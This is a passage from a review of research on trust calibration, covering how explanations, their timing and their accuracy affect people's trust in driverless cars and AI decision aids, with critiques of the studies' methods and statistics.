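A trust score cannot show by itself whether the trust is justified, because that also depends on how safe the system is. A score of 6 out of 7 might be too low for one robotaxi fleet and too high for another with ten times its crash rate. No formula converts a questionnaire score into an acceptable number of crashes per million miles.

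Researchers can learn more by checking whether trust changes with performance, which Lee and See call resolution. In Porter and Fealing's experiment, trust scores fell among people who used the 60% accurate sorter one picture at a time, but not among those who used the 90% accurate one. This is some evidence of resolution, though it does not show that either group's level of trust was right. In the next stage, people had to hand over four pictures at once, and trust fell by a similar amount in both groups, so it also responded to something other than accuracy.

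A survey could make a similar comparison for driverless cars by asking riders separately how much they trust Waymo's cars on surface streets and around freeway construction zones, where the company's record is worse. Equal trust in both would be a sign of low specificity.

Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, make the more basic objection that studies of calibration usually need a known right answer, and many real decisions have none. They imagine a hiker who asks an AI tool which of two paths to take as a storm approaches. The tool correctly recommends the shorter path, but that path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and is injured. The hiker might have done better to wait or turn back, but the tool offered neither option.

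Benk and Sokol accept that calibration is useful when the goal and the options are clear. A researcher can count how often an AI agent copies an invoice correctly and compare that with how often people check its work. But if a manager asks the agent to plan a company's expansion, people may disagree about the goal, so no one can sort the agent's outputs into right and wrong to calculate over-reliance.

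## How explanations change people's trust

Researchers test whether explanations affect trust by varying what people are told and keeping the rest of the situation the same. The results conflict, with some explanations raising trust, some lowering it, and some making no measurable difference. Higher trust also isn't always better.

### Reasons and timing

Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014), in *Why did my car just do that?*, tested spoken messages on 64 students in a driving simulator. The students drove, but the car braked automatically for hazards such as a pedestrian stepping into the road. About a second before it braked, one group heard what the car was doing ("Car is braking"), another heard why ("Obstacle ahead"), a third heard both in one sentence, and a fourth heard no message.

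Students who heard a reason gave the car higher marks for qualities such as intelligence and reliability, with an average total of 24.3 out of 40 compared with 21.4 for the others. Those who heard only the action drove worst, running over the edge of the road 2.8 times on average. Those who heard both drove most safely, with an average of 1.1 times, but they also felt the most anxious, annoyed and frustrated. Koo and colleagues suggest that hearing both gave drivers too much to process, while hearing only the action made them passive.

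The driving result may be partly due to chance. The researchers compared six measures of driving, and only this one differed between groups. Even if the messages had no effect, testing six independent measures at the usual 5% level would have about a one in four chance of producing at least one significant difference.

The timing of an explanation also affects trust. In *Look Who's Talking Now*, Du, Haspiel and colleagues (2019) took 32 people on four short drives in a simulated Level 4 car. Each drive included three surprises, such as a sudden change of route. On one drive, a voice explained the car's response seven seconds before it acted, and on another, within a second afterwards. A third drive had no explanations, and on the fourth the voice asked for permission to act. People rated their trust highest when the car explained itself before acting. They considered the car that asked permission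 less intelligent than the one that explained and then acted. None of the versions changed their anxiety.

When Du and colleagues averaged trust across the drives with early and late explanations, it was no higher than on the drive without explanations. This average hides the benefit of the early explanations. But some of the difference in trust may come from the surprising events themselves, which varied between drives. For example, one early explanation was about slowing for an oversized vehicle, and one late explanation was about changing lanes around a truck that had stopped abruptly.

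Timing could account for some of the disagreement in earlier research. Du and colleagues point out that explanations given before an action had generally improved people's attitudes. When the system in one study explained its requests to take over only afterwards, people understood it better but did not trust it more. An early explanation gives passengers time to prepare before the vehicle does something that frightens them.

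### Wrong explanations

In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024) showed 232 people short videos of simulated drives. Each person watched three versions of a scene in which the car drove identically but the explanation differed. In one scene, the correct explanation was that the car was braking for a pedestrian. The second version wrongly gave a cyclist as the reason, and the third also gave the wrong action, saying that the car was merging right.

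| Average response | Correct explanation | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the car (0–10) | 4.6 | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (0–10) | 6.4 | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| Confidence in the car's driving (0–10) | 5.2 | 3.7 | 2.8 |
| Would rely on the car rather than take control | 37% | 24% | 16% |

Wrong explanations made people think the car drove worse, although its driving had not changed. Their confidence fell further when the explanation described an action that would have caused a crash.

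This reaction is more sensible when the explanation reflects the perception that guides the car. Calling a pedestrian a cyclist is then evidence of a fault that could matter, as the changing labels did in Tempe. The mistake is much weaker evidence if the explanation has no influence on the driving, but a passenger cannot tell which kind of system they are riding in.

People in this experiment could compare three explanations of the same scene, so errors were easier to spot than they would be on a single ride. Every version included an explanation, so the experiment shows that wrong explanations reduce trust, but not that correct ones increase it. It also did not test explanations that sound right but misstate the system's actual reasons, an error a passenger could not detect.

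### More information on the screen

In an online study from Uppsala University, 206 licensed drivers looked at still images of a car's dashboard and imagined sitting behind the wheel. Half saw a simple display with a map and the speed. The others also saw the data the car was processing and the action it recommended. In one scenario, another car cut in on a highway, and in the other, the participant's car slowed on an empty street before a school came into view.

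*Information vs situation* (2025) reports that the two groups trusted the car about equally at the start of each story, and that the better-informed group trusted it slightly more when the surprise came. If one person were picked at random from each group, the better-informed one would have the higher trust score about 60% of the time, counting ties as half.

The information had less effect on what people said they would do, which ranged from checking their phone to taking over. It made a significant difference in only one of the six scenes, when the car slowed for no visible reason. *Blending Participatory Design and Artificial Awareness for Trustworthy Autonomous Vehicles* (Tanevska, Ratheesh Kumar and colleagues, 2025) analysed how the same people's choices shifted between leaving the car alone, staying alert and taking over. It found no significant difference between the groups in either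 story.

Explanations may even reduce trust when people think they are in danger. *Information vs situation* describes a 2020 experiment by Ha and colleagues. When people thought the situation was risky, they trusted a car most with no explanation and least with a detailed one. When the situation seemed safe, the order was reversed. A detailed explanation may draw attention to a danger that the passenger can do nothing about.

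Xie, Wang and He (2025), in *Effect of Riding Experience and HMI on Users’ Trust and Riding Comfort*, gave 16 people two half-hour rides each in a commercial driverless taxi in Guangzhou, China. On one ride, passengers could see a screen with the car's planned path and the traffic it had detected, and on the other, a cover hid this information. Seeing the information had no significant effect on trust or on how predictable the car seemed. The first ride raised trust by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and most of that gain remained when people returned at least three days later.

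This is weak evidence that such displays are useless. With 16 people, the study could reliably detect only large effects. The passengers also had to watch a documentary and answer questions about it, so they may have barely looked at the path. *What and When to Explain?*, which used mixed reality to test displays in real vehicles, reports that showing what the car detected improved trust and perceived safety, even when the display gave no reasons for the car's actions. The gain in trust from the first ride is more useful to an operator, but those rides were smooth and the passengers had volunteered for them.

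### Advice from AI systems

A robotaxi passenger can rarely act on an explanation. But people can accept or reject an AI system's advice, so researchers can check whether explanations improve those decisions.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues asked about 1,600 people to judge whether reviews were positive or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. They had help from an AI system that was about as accurate as they were. Some saw only its answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation, such as the words in a review that most influenced its answer. The system's help improved people's decisions, but explanations did not improve them further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the system's answer whether it was right or wrong.

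In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested the kind of interpretable model that Rudin recommends. Across a series of experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model used either two or eight features, and only some participants could see how it weighted them. People who could see the workings of the two-feature model were better at predicting its output, but they did not follow it more closely. Seeing a model's workings also made people worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, such as its price for an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers suspect that the extra information overloaded participants.

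This result doesn't necessarily contradict the pneumonia project, where a readable rule exposed a dangerous error. The doctors in that project knew the subject and were examining the model itself, while the people pricing apartments were using the model to do another job.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues, reports a more encouraging result from five experiments with 731 people. Participants tried to find the right exit from a maze with an AI system's help. In easy mazes, explanations made little difference, because people could find the exit themselves. In hard mazes, highlighting the system's proposed path reduced over-reliance. Solving a large maze takes a long time, but anyone can quickly see whether a highlighted path runs through a wall. Explanations that were harder to check helped less, and paying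 people more for correct answers also made them less likely to accept the system's wrong answers.

Language models can write a fluent explanation for almost any answer. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Sunnie Kim and colleagues, 2025), a study of 308 people, found that explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers, even though the answers were no more accurate.

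Average accuracy can hide the harm done when explanations lead people to trust wrong answers. Chenglei Si and colleagues had 80 people check factual claims using either a language model's explanations or passages from a search. Overall accuracy was similar, and the people with explanations worked faster, but they relied too much on the model when its explanation was wrong. Asking the model to argue both for and against each claim reduced this overreliance, though people still did no better than with the search results.

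### Telling people about a model's limitations

One remedy is to warn people in advance. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* with 418 adults in Britain without special expertise. Each person reviewed 15 pictures of skin lesions. An AI system provided a melanoma score, a reliability score for its prediction, and a heat map.

Each group received a different introduction to the system. One group saw no examples of its predictions, and others saw confident predictions, unconfident ones, or one of each. The last group saw one of each and also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could greatly change the prediction. After each case, people rated their trust in the prediction and estimated its accuracy.

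The warning about limitations affected these ratings, though not consistently across the researchers' measures of calibration. The warning had no clear effect on answers to a general trust questionnaire at the end, once the researchers allowed for earlier differences between people. Whether the examples were confident or unconfident made no difference. Calibration did not improve over the 15 cases.

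Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than the introduction they received beforehand. On average, the set of cases accounted for 31% of the variation in calibration, meaning how far trust ratings were from the system's measured performance, while the introduction accounted for about 3%. Part of this difference comes from the way they measured calibration. Someone who rated every prediction 70 out of 100 would be 10 points off for a set with 80% accuracy and 30 points off for a set with 40%, even if they noticed no difference between the sets. For the trust ratings themselves, the figures were much closer, about 6% for the cases and 5% for the introduction.

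### Why the results conflict

This is partly because people treat an explanation as a sign of competence. In 2019 Malin Eiband and colleagues compared real explanations from a nutrition app with "placebic" ones, which had the form of an explanation but no useful content. People reported similar trust with both. People in Kaufman's experiment may also have judged the car's ability partly by how good its explanations seemed, which would explain why wrong explanations lowered their opinion of the driving.

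People also tend to overestimate how much they understand. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002) asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. Their ratings fell after they had to write step-by-step accounts of how the devices worked. Rozenblit and Keil called this overestimation the illusion of explanatory depth. Michael Chromik and colleagues found a similar effect in 2021 with SHAP explanations of an AI model. People without technical training felt they understood the model less after the researchers tested them on it. A passenger who watches pedestrians appear as neat outlines on a screen may likewise feel they understand the car without knowing what it would do in fog.

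Checking an AI system's advice also takes effort. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues made people think before they could use the advice, for example by requiring them to give their own answer first. This reduced over-reliance more than ordinary explanations did, but people liked the most effective designs least. Drivers in Koo's study also disliked the message that went with their best driving.

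Vasconcelos and colleagues treat checking as a choice between costs and benefits. In a simplified version, a person checks an answer when

p × L > c

where p is the chance they give to the answer being wrong, L is the loss from accepting a wrong answer, and c is the cost of checking. Suppose an AI agent fills in a payment, the person thinks there is a 10% chance of an error, and an error would cost $50. Checking is then worth $5. If finding the original invoice takes $8 worth of effort, the person will skip it. An explanation that displays the relevant line of the invoice might cut the effort to $1, so checking becomes worthwhile. But a fluent paragraph might instead convince the person that the chance of an error is only 1%. Checking would then be worth 50 cents, and they would skip even the $1 check.

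An explanation can therefore reduce over-reliance by making errors easier to find, or increase it by making errors seem less likely. The highlighted path in a maze made the system's answer easy to check, but highlighted words in a review did not, because people still had to read the review to know whether the system was right. Sources make a language model's answer easier to check, and a contradiction in its explanation makes an error seem more likely. Kaufman's participants could check an explanation by looking at the road, which may be why errors in the explanations damaged trust so much.

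The account may also explain why people stop checking reliable systems. If an agent makes one $50 error in 10,000 payments, checking a payment saves half a cent on average, so skipping any one check is sensible. But if people skip every check, an agent that makes a million payments would make about 100 errors that nobody catches.

The effort of checking explains less about messages in cars, where people often have no decision to make. There, an explanation may help mainly by making a sudden movement less surprising. That would fit Du's experiment, where early explanations had an advantage, and the Uppsala study, where extra information at surprising moments had a small effect.

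### The average effect

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies published between 2017 and 2024, mostly of AI that does not generate text or images. They found an average correlation of 0.196 between explainability and trust, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.17 to 0.22. Squaring that correlation suggests that explainability would account for about 4% of the variation in trust. They call the correlation moderate in the abstract but weak in the main text, and "weak" is the better description.

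The correlation varies widely between studies. Atf and Lewis estimate that 78% of the variation in results reflects real differences rather than chance. The true correlations have an estimated variance of 0.009, or a standard deviation of about 0.095. If they follow a normal distribution, about 95% of them lie between roughly 0 and 0.4, so explainability may be almost unrelated to trust in some settings.

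Even a reliable correlation would not prove that explanations cause trust, since people who already trust a system may find its explanations clearer. It is also unclear how some of the studies contributed to the analysis, because Atf and Lewis excluded qualitative studies that lacked the necessary statistics, yet describe 30 of the 90 studies as measuring trust through methods such as interviews and observation. More importantly, a study in which explanations led people to trust a bad system would strengthen the correlation.

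### What the experiments leave out

Few of these experiments put anyone in danger. People who watch a video or sit in a simulator know they cannot be hurt, and researchers cannot ethically stage near misses in traffic to see which explanation helps. Xie's passengers took a risk, but their rides were uneventful, so the study could not test whether a planned path on a screen would reassure someone after the car had braked hard for no obvious reason.

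The experiments were also short. Du's drives lasted six to eight minutes each, and Xie's passengers rode twice. A regular passenger might find a spoken explanation helpful on the first ride and irritating by the fiftieth. After hundreds of correct explanations, they might also stop paying attention and miss one that revealed a fault.

Most participants were drivers, passengers or users, but autonomous vehicles also affect people who never chose to use them. A cyclist beside a robotaxi, for example, cannot hear the voice inside it. *Information vs situation* describes a virtual-reality study by Hou and colleagues, which found that displays for cyclists could make them more confident when merging near an autonomous vehicle. The researchers also warned that cyclists might rely on the displays too much, which could be more dangerous than having no explanation.

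The largest gap in the research concerns the safety of whole systems. The driving experiments explained individual actions or showed what the car was processing. None gave people a fleet's crash record, a summary of its safety case or the result of an independent audit, which participants in the British workshops preferred to explanations. Who provides the information may matter too. Atf and Lewis describe a tool that showed Vienna residents their carbon footprints. Detailed accounts of the calculations did little to change residents' views of the tool. They trusted it largely because they believed researchers had built it rather than a company seeking profit.

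Researchers could test this by randomly giving people a crash record, an auditor's finding or an account of the software, and then offering them a real ride. To find out whether the information made people's trust better calibrated as well as higher, they would need to describe at least two fleets, one much safer than the other, and see whether people's willingness to ride increased only for the safer one.
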